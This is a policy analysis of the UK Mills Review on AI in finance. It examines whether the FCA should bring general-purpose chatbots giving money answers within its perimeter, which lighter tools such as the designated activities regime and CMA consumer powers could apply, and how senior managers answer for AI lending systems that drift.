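Suppose a small company builds a budgeting app on another company's model, and the app recommends an unsuitable fund. Licensing model developers would give the FCA power over the company that trained the model, which may never have heard of the app. Rules for the app or the activity would apply to the company the customer dealt with. A requirement that the model never name a fund might have prevented the bad answer, but it would also stop an authorised adviser from using the same model to draft recommendations.

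Mills comes closest to endorsing a broad approach when he says the FCA should ensure that "influence over financial outcomes faces appropriate oversight regardless of where it sits". Read alone, that could justify any of the four. But he also calls the activity-based perimeter "broadly sound", and a licence for developers would depart from it, because building a model is not a financial activity. He wants interventions to "target specific activities without requiring full authorisation". He does call for systemic oversight of model providers, because he is concerned that many banks may depend on the same supplier, but that has little to do with what a chatbot tells someone about their ISA.

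His wording blurs the difference between a model and an app. He gives ChatGPT as an example of "general-purpose LLMs", although it is an app that runs on OpenAI's models. The study he recommends would examine how people use these tools, so it would mostly be about the apps.

### Mills's argument

Mills makes his argument over two chapters. It has six premises:

1. Many people rely on general-purpose tools when making money decisions.
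2. The answers can work like financial advice.
3. Some of those answers may fall outside the regulatory perimeter.
4. Many users do not know that they lack protection.
5. Regulated firms carry duties when they give similar help.
6. Referral fees, paid placement and similar arrangements may become established before oversight adapts.

He concludes that the FCA should investigate now. Slaughter and May noted a related but more general point from Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England, that regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules are still sufficient as AI improves.

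An argument for regulating the tools would also have to show that they do more harm than good, that existing law cannot deal with the harm, and that new rules would work on companies that could stop answering. Mills does not try to show any of this, and most objections to his premises are really objections to regulation.

### How much harm is there?

The premise that use is widespread has the best support. Roughly one in six people surveyed for the Mills Review had used AI for a personal finance task. EconoTimes reported on a July survey of people aged 18 to 40 who invested or were thinking about it, in which about 80% of the less experienced had used AI for help with investing. The Mills Review also says that reliance is "growing", which is probably true, though a single survey cannot show it.

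But widespread use does not show that people are being harmed. Debt advisers have reported that AI misled some clients, but they give no figures, so a regulator that wrote rules on this evidence would be guessing at the size of the problem.

However, better evidence is unlikely to reach the FCA through complaints, because someone misled by a general-purpose chatbot has nowhere in the financial system to complain. Someone has to look for that evidence, which is a good reason for a study but a poor one for immediate rules. Mills seems to agree, since he wants the thresholds for intervention to focus on "observed consumer harm, market distortion or regulatory arbitrage" (exploiting gaps between stricter and looser rules).

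The study would have to measure benefits too. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their savings. As a result, 200 of them move £10,000 from an account paying 1% to one paying 4%, and gain £300 each in a year, or £60,000 in total. Another 20 act on a wrong answer about tax and lose £2,000 each, or £40,000 in total. The group is £20,000 better off. If 40 people act on the wrong answer instead of 20, the group is £20,000 worse off. These figures are invented, and the study would need real ones, which nobody has. Even in the better case, 20 people have lost £2,000 each with no route to compensation, so a net benefit wouldn't settle whether the models should be regulated directly.

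### Can a tool built for everything be an adviser?

An AI company could reply that it did not design its general-purpose model to recommend pensions, and that people use the same system to write wedding speeches and fix software. Newspapers, search engines and relatives also influence financial decisions without FCA authorisation. A human adviser, by contrast, gathers the relevant facts and takes responsibility for the recommendation.

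This is a fairly strong defence for a developer that supplies a model to other businesses, because the developer may not know how they use it. It is weaker for the operator of a consumer app. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on systems it controls so, unlike the maker of a spreadsheet, it can change how its product responds while customers are using it. If a customer asks about pensions, OpenAI could make the app ask for missing facts, check the current tax rules or suggest a regulated adviser.

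Mills also writes that he has not observed technology firms trying to enter financial services as a core business line, which counts against any suggestion that they are secretly running advice businesses. But his point is about effect, not intent. A person who puts £20,000 into a fund because a chatbot recommended it suffers the same losses if the fund falls, whatever the company intended.

A chatbot's answer still differs in real ways from an adviser's service, and Mills is sometimes too quick to treat them as equivalent. In his table of regulatory pressures, he says personalised AI recommendations may make "functional equivalence" visible. Whether they are equivalent depends on what users do with the answer. If most people compare it with other sources, as they told pollsters they did, the chatbot may be closer to a newspaper's money pages. The study should find out how often people act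 on the answer alone.

### Whether existing law is enough

The gap Mills worries about may be smaller than it looks, because existing legal tests may already cover some answers from general-purpose models, such as one that names a fund for a user who has described her income and goals. If Fatchett is right to dispute the FCA's published view, the FCA could enforce existing law before anyone writes new rules.

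But a study would help even if it found no gap, because an AI company cannot currently be sure whether it needs authorisation, and its users cannot be sure what the law requires of it. The study might also lead to a large change, even if the FCA chose only to "amend guidance". If the FCA stated in that guidance that naming a fund in a chat normally requires authorisation, the largest AI companies would have to apply for it, change their products or risk prosecution. They would then face something close to direct regulation without any new legislation.

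Providers' location is a further difficulty. The biggest are American, and the law excludes from regulation some advice that overseas companies give to people who approach them first. The Treasury could propose narrowing that exclusion, and a company with UK offices and paying UK subscribers has good reasons to comply. The FCA would have far less power over a small foreign operator with neither, and almost none over somebody who downloads a freely available model and runs it on a laptop. Any rules would therefore work best on the best-known chatbots and could push some users towards less careful ones.

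### Telling users that they lack protection

Mills's finding about people's ignorance of their protection does not by itself justify regulation. If people wrongly believe they are protected, the obvious remedy is to tell them they are not. A notice is inexpensive, leaves the chatbot available and can appear when someone asks which fund to buy. The FCA has asked AI providers for such disclaimers.

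A notice does not give a user the right to compensation, though. Knowing that she lacks this right helps her only if she has another source of help or can judge the answer for herself. People also stop reading warnings that they see every day.

The FCA could fairly easily test whether notices work. It could show some users a prominent warning and others none, then compare what the two groups believe about protection and what they do with the model's answer. If the warning improved people's understanding but they still followed bad recommendations, it would be weak grounds for leaving the regulatory perimeter unchanged.

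### Different duties for similar help

Mills calls the difference in obligations "competitive asymmetry". A bank that helps a customer choose a fund must follow the Consumer Duty and the rules on advice and promotions, and must answer complaints. A general-purpose chatbot might have as much influence on the same customer without those obligations. The bank may then offer less help, or none, while the chatbot continues to answer the customer's questions.

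Regulators could remove that difference by loosening the rules for banks instead of tightening them for chatbots. Mills is open to this, and suggests that if AI becomes more capable and less prone to error, the FCA could rethink targeted support so that firms can use AI to help people individually. That could help people without an adviser more than making ChatGPT follow the rules that limit what banks can tell customers.

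A bank may profit from the fund it recommends, and the customer may trust it more because the FCA supervises it. A chatbot company that only collects a subscription has no stake in which fund the user buys. It is reasonable for the two to have different duties while that remains true, but the case for equal treatment gets much stronger if the chatbot company starts taking money from the firms it recommends.

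### Referral fees and paid placement

Suppose a chatbot's operator earns £50 for each customer it sends to an investment platform that charges 0.45% a year, and nothing for sending them to a rival that charges 0.15%. Someone investing £20,000 would pay £90 a year at the first platform and £30 at the second. Few would notice the extra £60, but if 20,000 such users followed the paid recommendation, the operator would make £1 million and the users would together overpay by £1.2 million a year.

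Mills expects arrangements like this, along with subscription tiers and preferential routing, to develop outside the FCA's perimeter. His evidence is mostly about how the market could develop. Existing law is also strongest here, because the rules on arranging and promotions may already apply. One could reasonably argue that the FCA should wait for an actual deal and then apply them.

Waiting works only if the FCA knows about the deal. Users cannot tell from an answer whether a payment affected it, and a model might favour a partner in some conversations but not others. Once an operator depends on referral income to fund a free service, removing that income will also be more disruptive for its users. Mills wants the FCA to talk to platforms and providers early partly to "reduce the likelihood of disruptive intervention". This is his most persuasive reason for looking now, because it does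 not depend on showing that chatbots have already caused widespread losses.

### What if chatbots refuse to answer?

The most serious drawback of direct regulation could be that cautious companies refuse to answer UK users' questions about investments, pensions and debts. Acting without authorisation is a crime, and a typical subscription might bring in £20 a month, so a company could decide that answering isn't worth the risk. People who can afford an adviser would barely notice, but the loss would fall on those who have none, including some who find it easier to describe their debts to a machine than to a person.

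Mills writes that personalised recommendations from general-purpose models could help people who cannot get traditional advice and whose needs are too individual for targeted support. He wants early clarity partly so that responsible innovation can continue.

A narrow rule would reduce the danger. It could apply only when chatbots recommend a named investment or take commission, leaving them free to explain a pension or compare types of account. Without requiring full authorisation, it could also make companies use accurate sources and give users a way to complain. Because companies compete for users, they would have some reason to keep answering. But they might still find a broad refusal easier to build than a fine legal distinction, especially if the UK is a small part of their business. The FCA would need to ask them and test their products before assuming they would comply as it hoped.

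A regulator that drove chatbots away from money questions would also need to consider where people would go instead. Mills's seventh recommendation, a free public AI service for financial information and guidance, might have been an alternative. The FCA has declined to create it, according to *What is the FCA Mills Review?*, an explainer by Curvestone AI, a company that sells compliance software. Without that service, people would go back to existing free services, search engines, social media and friends.

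### What recommendation 1 asks for

Mills's first recommendation is to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter". In the short term, he wants the FCA to consider reviewing the "scale, nature and impact" of general-purpose LLMs outside the perimeter. The review would cover how people use AI for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt management, and how far they are handing decisions over to it. It would also look at possible harm to consumers and the effects on competition, innovation, growth and market integrity.

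Policy and competition specialists would work with lawyers, who would have three main questions:

- How does the boundary between advice and guidance work in a conversation?
- When does a general-purpose tool meet the test of acting "by way of business"?
- How do the rules on promotions and arranging deals apply when one continuous exchange moves from explanation to action?

The FCA would then either amend its guidance, propose perimeter changes to the government, or keep its current approach. Mills does not say which he prefers, though he notes that guidance can provide clarity without legislation. These options overlap, because new guidance could either confirm that most chatbot answers need no authorisation or bring many of them inside the perimeter. Keeping the current approach would leave the dispute about the FCA's published position unresolved, unless the FCA also explained its legal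 reasoning.

Around this review he builds what he calls a staged approach to managing the perimeter:

1. **Monitoring:** keep track of how much people rely on AI, evidence of harm, the move towards greater autonomy, and new commercial models.
2. **Engagement:** talk to platforms, AI providers and financial firms about where their products may approach the perimeter.
3. **Intervention:** prepare graduated tools for specific activities, with a route from monitoring to supervision or enforcement.
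4. **Coordination:** strengthen agreements with bodies that have powers outside the perimeter, including the Competition and Markets Authority.
5. **New powers:** make the case to government for stronger powers over suppliers, designated activities and digital markets.

The last stage is in the long-term part of the recommendation, where Mills also asks the FCA to keep checking whether an activity-based perimeter still works. He thinks a general-purpose technology could provide the economic equivalent of a regulated service without meeting the legal definition of the activity.

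The weakest part of this plan is the step from monitoring to intervention. Mills wants thresholds based on evidence but does not suggest any. He does not say whether 100 documented losses would be enough, or 10,000, or whether a few very large ones would count for more. Without some figure or example agreed beforehand, the FCA could keep monitoring almost indefinitely and still say it was following his advice.

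Mills's timetable is also unclear. He says in one place that the FCA should consider "conducting" the review within three to six months of the report, but two pages later he recommends that it is "finalised" in that time. Three months from publication was 6 October 2026, and six months is 6 January 2027. The FCA could start in early January and be on time under the first wording, but under the second it should have findings by then. Mills also writes that the review should begin "as soon as practicable", which suggests that he meant the second.

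Finishing a perimeter review by January would be quick. The Mills Review took just over five months from formal launch to publication, and Mills had started work before the launch. A perimeter review would have to cover five kinds of financial product, several areas of law and an industry whose main companies the FCA does not supervise. It could finish by January if it relied on evidence Mills had already gathered and concentrated on the legal questions, but measuring harm properly would take longer.

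### Has the perimeter review begun?

By early December 2026, the FCA did not appear to have published terms of reference, a call for evidence or any findings for a separate perimeter review. But officials had said a good deal about which outcome they favoured.

On 2 September, a House of Lords committee asked the FCA whether platforms such as ChatGPT should come within its remit. One peer had found AI useful for understanding insurance. David Geale, now the FCA's executive director for consumers, payments and competition, replied, "We do not regulate the AI companies, as things stand." Insurance Post's *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* reports that he acknowledged Mills had recommended a review of the perimeter. Eight days later, the FCA was still "considering" such a review, Hughes reported.

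Rusu (2026) gave the fuller response on 19 October in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, a speech at a Bloomberg event. Curvestone AI quotes her as saying that the FCA was "embedding 6 of the 7 recommendations into live work immediately". Since the FCA turned down only the public AI service, the six must include the recommendation on the perimeter.

It is less clear what embedding that recommendation involves. Professional Adviser reported that Rusu accepted that the line between regulated and unregulated AI advice was blurring, but preferred clarifying it to simply expanding the FCA's remit. Grice (2026) reported in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* that the FCA wanted AI providers to do more to protect consumers. But EconoTimes reported that the FCA set no deadline for the disclaimers it requested. The FCA also has little power to insist on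 them if the providers are outside its perimeter.

Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, went further and said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). She may have meant a new AI law, which Mills did not propose either. But moving the perimeter also requires legislation, so her remark seems to rule out the second of his three outcomes, at least for now. If so, the FCA settled on its answer barely two weeks into his window, without publishing the evidence on use, harm and competition that he wanted it to gather first.

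Some of the work may be going on in private. The Treasury and the FCA agreed in April to work together on how AI affects the perimeter, and the FCA may be using its contacts with AI companies to gather evidence. In November it said that some AI agents may need authorisation, which answers a small part of Mills's legal question, though O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*, described the statement mainly as a warning to firms to communicate transparently. Curvestone AI reports that the FCA did not intend to respond to Mills by consulting and reporting on progress, and preferred to work directly with industry on testing and monitoring. It may therefore never publish a separate review of the perimeter.

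The FCA's regular perimeter report would be a natural place to publish the legal analysis. The last one came out on 26 March 2026. If the next follows a year later, it will come out about 11 weeks after Mills's window closes.

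## Options short of licensing AI companies

Making AI companies apply for full authorisation would be a heavy response to poor answers about savings, because most of what ChatGPT does has nothing to do with money. Several lighter tools already exist, and Mills wants the FCA to be able to use two of them more directly.

Suppose Ben has £10,000 and asks a chatbot for the best easy-access savings account. The chatbot puts an account paying 3.6% first because the bank pays the chatbot's operator £40 for each new customer, which the chatbot does not mention. An account paying 4.4%, from a bank that pays no commission, comes fifth. Ben opens the first account and earns £80 less over the next year. If 50,000 people do the same, they earn £4 million less in interest and the operator makes £2 million. Mills worries that AI could make this sort of steering harder to notice, because people get a conversational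 answer instead of a list showing which providers are included.

| Tool | Who uses it | What triggers it | What it could require | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter guidance | FCA | Doubt about what existing law covers | Nothing new | Months |
| Designated activities regime | Treasury, then FCA | The Treasury designates an activity | Compliance with rules for that activity, or a ban on it | A year or more |
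| Digital markets powers | Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | A company has entrenched power in a digital activity | Fair conduct towards users and rivals | Slow, as the CMA must investigate first |
| Consumer law | CMA, or the FCA through the courts | An unfair practice | An end to the practice, and fines | In force now, but cases take time |
| Cooperation agreements | Regulators | Regulators agree to work together | Nothing from companies | Weeks or months |

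The speeds are rough estimates.

### Guidance, and pressure on the bank

The FCA could issue new perimeter guidance without legislation, but this would do little to help Ben because ordinary savings accounts fall outside the rules on investment advice. The FCA could also explain when a paid recommendation becomes a financial promotion, though the promotion rules have exemptions for deposits too. Guidance would be much more useful if the chatbot had ranked investment funds by commission.

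The FCA may be able to act more quickly through its rules for banks. According to its website, its rules for authorised firms can also cover some of their unregulated activities. It could try to stop banks paying a chatbot's operator for customers unless the chatbot discloses the payment, and it would not need any power over the operator to do so. This would work only when a regulated firm's money causes the problem, and not, for example, when a chatbot ranks accounts badly because its interest rates are out of date.

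### Rules for a designated activity

The designated activities regime (DAR) was made for activities that need some rules but not a licence. When the government proposed it, ministers did not think everyone involved in financial markets should have to become authorised, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Services and Markets Bill*. The Treasury chooses an activity, and anyone who carries it on must follow the FCA's rules for it, but the rest of their business is unaffected. The FCA's *Designated activities regime* says the regime could be used for an activity that needs regulation but for which authorisation would be disproportionate, which is close to how Mills sees chatbots.

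The legal test for designating an activity under Part 5A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 is broad. The activity must be connected with UK financial markets or with financial products sold to or by people in the UK, so ranking savings accounts for UK customers would probably qualify. The Treasury can define an activity by how people carry it on, so it could cover personal recommendations in a chat but not a newspaper's best-buy table. It can also apply the restrictions to companies outside the UK, which matters because the biggest chatbot companies are American.

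In Ben's case, the FCA could make the operator disclose its commission beside the ranking, keep a record of how it ranked the accounts, and deal with complaints. It could also direct one company to stop a particular practice, and the Treasury could ban paid rankings. But the FCA can make rules and give directions only as far as the Treasury's regulations allow. Ben would be entitled to compensation for a breach only if those regulations provided for it.

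Both Houses of Parliament must normally approve draft regulations before the Treasury can designate an activity. In urgent cases, section 71S of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Treasury make the regulations first, but they lapse after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approve them. The FCA would still have to write its rules.

The DAR has moved slowly so far. The framework took effect on 29 August 2023, and its first regulations, on securitisation (the packaging of loans into investments), followed on 1 November 2024, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Introduction to a parallel universe*. The regulations that let the FCA investigate and fine people under the regime came out in January 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Designated Activities) (Supervision and Enforcement) Regulations* (2025).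 The Treasury has mainly used the DAR to replace rules inherited from the EU. For chatbots, it would have no such rules to start from, so a year looks optimistic.

### Two kinds of power at the CMA

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gives the CMA one set of powers over dominant technology companies and another over businesses that treat consumers unfairly.

Before the CMA can use its digital markets powers, it must find that a company has "strategic market status" in a digital activity. The conditions include a link to the UK, substantial and entrenched market power, a position of strategic significance and a minimum turnover, according to the contents list in Better Regulation's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* (2024). The CMA can then set conduct requirements for the company or intervene to increase competition, according to PPA's *DMCC decoded*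 (2025). A conduct requirement might make the company behind a dominant AI assistant explain how the assistant ranks products.

It may be hard to show that a chatbot's market power is entrenched. Mills's chart of the AI supply chain calls phone operating systems a duopoly but places model providers in "fast moving model competition". If people can easily leave ChatGPT for Gemini or Claude, OpenAI's position may not count as entrenched. An assistant that Apple or Google builds into a phone is more likely to qualify. A small chatbot company would not qualify, however badly it misled Ben.

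Consumer law has no such size threshold and suits Ben's case much better. The 2024 Act's rules on unfair commercial practices took effect on 6 April 2025. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, a business that offers products to consumers must generally not leave out material information. The bank's payment for first place seems material, since Ben would probably have looked further down the list if he had known about it.

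Schedule 20 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also lists 32 practices that are always unfair, but undisclosed payment for a higher ranking is not one of them. The list does ban paid promotion disguised as editorial content "in the media", but a private answer to Ben may not count as that. It also bans giving the false impression that a trader is not acting for business purposes, which might apply if the chatbot told Ben it had nothing to gain from his choice. Otherwise, the CMA would probably have to rely on the general rule about omissions.

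In March 2026 the CMA published guidance for businesses whose AI agents do things such as recommend products. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for what its agent does even if another company designed or supplied it (Taylor Wessing, 2026), so the operator could not easily blame the model. The guidance is not legally binding, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, but it sets out what the CMA expects of companies.

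The CMA can decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to £300,000 or 10% of its global annual turnover, whichever is greater, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The FCA can already enforce this law, but it has to go to court. The courts can also impose fines of up to 10% of global turnover, according to another law firm, Mills & Reeve. The FCA could therefore act against a chatbot operator that hides its commission, even if the operator needs no authorisation.

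A fine would not by itself return Ben's £80, and few people would go to court over that amount. According to Lewis Silkin's *Get DMCC ready* (2025), consumers' own rights to redress under the new Act still needed further regulations in March 2025, and older remedies applied in the meantime.

### Honest mistakes

Consumer law is a less convincing option when nobody has hidden anything. Suppose no bank paid the operator, and the chatbot put the 3.6% account first because it misread a table of rates. Ben still loses £80, but the operator gains nothing from the mistake.

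The Law Commission's doubts about how well consumer law fits AI seem justified here. Ben has to show what the chatbot told him, and it might answer differently if he asks again. The operator can say it warned him to check important facts. If he pays for a subscription, he may be able to argue that the operator did not provide the service with reasonable care and skill, as the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires. But nobody has settled what reasonable care means for an assistant that answers questions on almost any subject.

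The Designated Activities Regime (DAR) would be more useful for dealing with inaccurate answers. The FCA could require operators to use current product data, test their answers and correct known faults, without having to prove that anyone had acted unfairly. Hidden commission is a weaker reason for new financial rules, even though it is the more obvious abuse, because consumer law probably already forbids it.

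### Agreements between regulators

The FCA has memorandums of understanding with other regulators on sharing information and dividing work. Mills wants to strengthen them. In Ben's case, the FCA might learn about the commission from the bank's records and pass the evidence to the CMA, which could investigate the chatbot's operator.

An agreement of this kind gives regulators no new power over companies, but it settles who will take a case. Without one, two regulators may each assume that the other is dealing with it. Cooperation can also be quick. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, whose members include the FCA and the CMA, asked for views on AI agents at the end of 2025. According to TLT's *Agentic AI*, that call for views had fed into the CMA's consumer work by March, when the CMA published its guidance.

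Mills also wants the Financial Ombudsman Service, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, the Money and Pensions Service and The Pensions Regulator to jointly consider the effects of AI. They could start by counting how many people the Ombudsman has to turn away when they complain about a chatbot. This would be cheap and would give the FCA some of the evidence of harm it lacks.

### The new powers Mills wants

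In the longer term, Mills recommends that the FCA consider asking the government for "direct DAR powers". He also wants "direct DMCC powers", meaning powers under the 2024 Act, for the FCA and other sector regulators. (He suggests stronger powers over critical third parties as well.)

Mills does not define either phrase. Direct DAR powers probably means letting the FCA designate activities itself, since it already makes the rules for activities the Treasury designates. Direct powers under the 2024 Act could mean the power to regulate dominant platforms, the power to fine companies for breaking consumer law without going to court, or both. The fining power would mainly change how the FCA enforces consumer law, but the power over platforms would make it a second regulator of big technology companies.

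One argument for these options is speed. The DAR took 14 months to produce its first set of rules, and AI models change much faster than that. The FCA also knows more than the CMA about savings accounts and pensions. Linklaters' *Consumer deep dive* notes that the CMA has not made regulated sectors an enforcement priority. That is sensible for banks, which the FCA supervises anyway. But both regulators could give low priority to a chatbot that recommends savings accounts, the CMA because the subject is finance and the FCA because the company is not authorised.

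The main objection to letting the FCA designate activities itself under the DAR is that it would decide the limits of its own remit. At present, ministers propose a designation and Parliament votes on it. Removing that step would save some time, but the FCA would still have to consult and write rules. Giving the FCA this power would also take an Act of Parliament, whereas the Treasury could designate chatbot recommendations under existing law. If the FCA wants rules soon, it would do better to persuade the Treasury to use the existing regime.

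Giving every sector regulator the CMA's direct powers under the 2024 Act could create overlap. If an AI assistant used the same hidden-commission system to recommend savings accounts, broadband and flights, the FCA, Ofcom, the Civil Aviation Authority and the CMA could each investigate it. Linklaters thinks it "highly unlikely" that a business would face consumer enforcement under both the 2024 Act and the Consumer Duty, but it is judging the present arrangements, in which only the CMA can impose fines directly under the Act. Regulators could agree on who leads, though giving the CMA more staff for financial cases might be simpler.

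The case for giving the FCA direct consumer enforcement powers is reasonable, but the change is not urgent, because the FCA can already go to court and has not yet shown that this is too slow for chatbot cases. The case for letting it designate activities is weaker. The FCA seems unlikely to press for either power soon, since one of its senior officials said in October that it would not advocate legislative change on AI.

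### How other countries would deal with Ben's chatbot

In Annex VI, Mills compares how eight jurisdictions approach AI in general. He describes no rule made specifically for general-purpose chatbots that answer questions about money, and he finds no common international standards emerging on consumer protection. The examples below therefore describe how each jurisdiction's rules might apply to these chatbots.

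The European Union's AI Act covers all sectors. In finance, its strictest duties apply to high-risk uses such as credit scoring and some insurance underwriting. A bank that used AI to decide whether to lend to Ben would have to meet them, but ranking savings accounts is not one of the examples Mills gives. The Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, but these don't make developers responsible for the quality of a savings recommendation. Ordinary EU consumer law is more relevant, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive specifically bans search results that hide payment for a higher ranking. The UK's list of banned practices has no such item. A chatbot's answer may not count as search results, but the UK could add a similar ban to its list and make clear that it covers chatbots.

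The United States has no single AI law of this kind. Mills describes a federal government that prefers light regulation, state laws that vary and keep changing, and financial regulators that mostly rely on existing rules. Ben's protection might therefore depend on where he lived. American regulators may also face harder cases sooner. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that users could connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT, starting in the United States, and a chatbot with access to Ben's balance can make a much more persuasive recommendation.

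China comes closest to regulating the ranking itself. It has rules for recommendation algorithms and generative AI, and companies must register new AI systems with the government. The authorities can therefore regulate the company behind a chatbot without first deciding whether the chatbot is giving financial advice. But the same system includes extensive content control and strong central oversight, so it is a poor model for a narrow British rule about commission.

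International bodies are mostly working on advice and shared principles. IOSCO, the global body for securities regulators, is developing tools with the FCA to help retail investors recognise and manage AI risks. These tools might teach Ben to ask who is paying for a recommendation, but they would not require the chatbot to disclose it.

### A free public money service

Mills's seventh recommendation, the free public AI service for money questions, would not regulate anyone. He is concerned that the best commercial models may be available only to people who can pay, or may have hidden conflicts of interest. If Ben could ask a service that took no commission, the chatbot's ranking would matter less.

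The Money and Pensions Service, a public body that provides free guidance, could run much of the proposed service, with the FCA as convenor and sponsor. Mills would also involve the Treasury, the Ombudsman, the compensation scheme, financial firms, consumer groups and debt advisers. The proposed service might offer guidance on savings and pensions, direct people to debt advice and redress, and help them spot scams. The partners could connect existing services through one interface, commission an outside company, or let the industry provide the service under public-interest governance.

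Such a service might not have helped Ben. Mills proposes guidance on savings but does not say whether the service would compare named accounts. If it only explained how to choose an account, Ben might still go back to the chatbot to ask for a specific one. If it ranked accounts, it would need complete and current data, and banks would dispute their rankings.

Mills does not settle how the service would be funded. Taxpayers could pay, or the government could raise a levy on financial firms, but under a levy, firms would help fund a service that might send their customers elsewhere. He acknowledges that the partners' incentives "may not be fully aligned". The running costs would depend on how many people used the service and how capable a model it needed, and he estimates neither.

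Liability is harder to settle. Mills wants the partners to define their responsibilities, but his recommendation does not say who would compensate a user for a wrong answer. If the service had a million conversations a year and made a serious mistake in 1% of them, it would give users wrong information 10,000 times a year, after the government had told them to trust it. If the service accepts no responsibility, those users are in much the same position as ChatGPT's users. If it promises compensation, it will need money for claims and may become so cautious that people stop using it.

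A public service built on official guidance could be more reliable than commercial chatbots on tax rates or pension rules, since chatbots in the Which? tests struggled most with current and local facts. It would still need independent testing and published error rates. Commercial models improve quickly, so a public service could look dated by the time it launched, particularly if each upgrade required agreement among a dozen organisations.

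The FCA has declined to create the service, but the Treasury or the Money and Pensions Service still could. A cheaper version might use existing chatbots. The Money and Pensions Service could publish its guidance in a form that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can easily find and quote, and pay for regular tests of whether they quote it correctly. This would reach people who never visit a government website, without the cost of building another chatbot, but Ben's chatbot could still list the bank that paid it above the others.

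## Why the Review proposed no new AI rules for financial firms

Mills wanted the FCA to consider asking for new powers over technology companies, but he proposed no new AI rules for the banks, insurers and other firms it already supervises. "We find that the overall regulatory framework remains sound," Mills writes, naming the Consumer Duty, the Senior Managers Regime and the operational resilience rules. He reports that respondents to his engagement paper wanted clarity on how to apply this framework to AI rather than changes to it. No firm argued for changing how the Senior Managers Regime holds individuals accountable, though many were working out how to keep complying as they automated more.

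Mills writes in his foreword that the pace of AI does not mean anyone should "rush to write rules", but he leaves open the possibility that the framework will need to change. His third recommendation is to monitor the move to autonomous models "and adapt regulatory frameworks", and he thinks the accountability rules could come under pressure without further guidance.

The respondents' silence about changing the rules is weaker evidence against new rules than it seems. Mills's engagement paper had already called it premature to recommend major changes to regulation, so anyone who wanted them had little reason to argue for them. "No firm argued" also covers only the businesses that would have to comply.

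### Rules, guidance and examples

Much of the disagreement about "new rules" is about which of three things the FCA should publish. The examples in the table are invented.

| | What it might say about AI lending | Effect on a lender |
|---|---|---|
| New rule | A lender must test every supplier's update on past applications before using it | Binding, and the FCA can fine a lender that breaks it |
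| Guidance on an existing rule | A manager who relies only on a supplier's own tests is unlikely to have taken reasonable steps | Not binding, but shows how the FCA reads the rule |
| Example of good or poor practice | One bank replayed 5,000 old applications through an update and found a fault | Shows what the FCA liked, without saying whether less would have been enough |

The FCA must normally consult and estimate costs and benefits before making a rule. Examples are much quicker to publish and easier to replace when the technology changes. But if an example describes a test on 5,000 old applications, a bank that tests only 500 cannot tell from it whether it has done enough.

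### What the existing rules require

The Consumer Duty covers four outcomes: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support. A bank using AI must therefore check that a product still suits the customers it was designed for, and that they pay a fair price, understand what the system tells them, and can get help. The Duty doesn't require the bank to use a particular kind of model or to explain every calculation the model makes. The FCA and three other UK regulators also agree that AI agents fall within existing regimes, according to Financial Institutions News.

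Under the Senior Managers Regime, a bank gives each senior manager a Statement of Responsibilities setting out what they answer for, and the FCA has to approve the appointment. If the bank then breaks a requirement in that manager's area, the FCA can take action against the manager for failing to take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in that position. The FCA has to prove that failure, so a breach by the bank does not automatically make the manager liable, but a manager with no record of what they did will find it hard to answer the accusation.

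Mills thinks this personal risk could be especially useful if firms race to adopt AI. A bank might accept a £5 million fine for a system that earns it £20 million, but the executive who approved the system is less likely to accept that trade-off if she could lose her career.

### A lending system that refuses the wrong people

Suppose a bank uses AI to assess 10,000 loan applications a month. It normally approves 6,000 of them, including 600 of the 1,000 from self-employed people. At the start of May, the supplier of the underlying model updates it, and the system begins to treat irregular income as a sign of credit risk. It now approves only 300 self-employed applicants a month. Engineers call such a change in a model's behaviour or performance "drift", though drift can also happen when the model stays the same and the world around it changes.

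The bank's overall approval rate falls from 60% to 57%, which could look like ordinary variation. But the rate for self-employed people halves. By the end of July the bank has turned away 900 people it would previously have accepted. If one of them borrows £8,000 elsewhere for three years at 14% instead of 8%, she pays about £800 more in interest.

The bank won't see the fault in its loan losses. A bank learns that it lent to the wrong person when they stop paying, but never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid. Its default rate might even improve, and a manager who looked only at that figure would conclude that the update had succeeded.

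The Consumer Duty does not entitle anyone to a loan, and a bank may decide to lend more cautiously, but this bank made no such decision. To defend itself, it would need to show that it had arranged to hear about updates, tested this one on applications whose results it already knew, and tracked approvals for different kinds of customer. It would also need to show that it acted once it found the fault, for instance by restoring the old version and reconsidering the 900 refusals. Blaming the supplier would not be enough, because the bank chose to use the model. If the refusals fell more heavily on one ethnic group, the bank could also face a discrimination claim.

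Suppose Claire, the executive responsible for the bank's lending, demanded weekly approval figures by type of customer and an analyst overlooked a warning. The bank may have breached the Duty, but Claire has a good defence. Her defence would be poor if she had approved the system on the supplier's word and seen only the overall approval rate.

The difficult case is the one in between, where Claire commissioned a thorough test but it included hardly any self-employed applicants because nobody had thought of them. She could argue that she relied on competent specialists, and the FCA could reply that irregular income is an obvious thing to test in a lending model. Mills reports that firms want clearer guidance on reasonable steps, and they need it for cases like this.

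### When the system acts without approval

Even if underwriters signed off every refusal, they might never notice that approvals for a whole group had halved, because each underwriter sees one plausible refusal at a time.

If the bank removes the underwriters and lets the system refuse people by itself, legal responsibility does not change. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) says the FCA has reminded firms that they and their senior managers keep their obligations when they use agents. But Claire needs different evidence, because she can no longer point to a human check on each case. She has to justify the limits she set, the alarms, and the bank's ability to stop the system.

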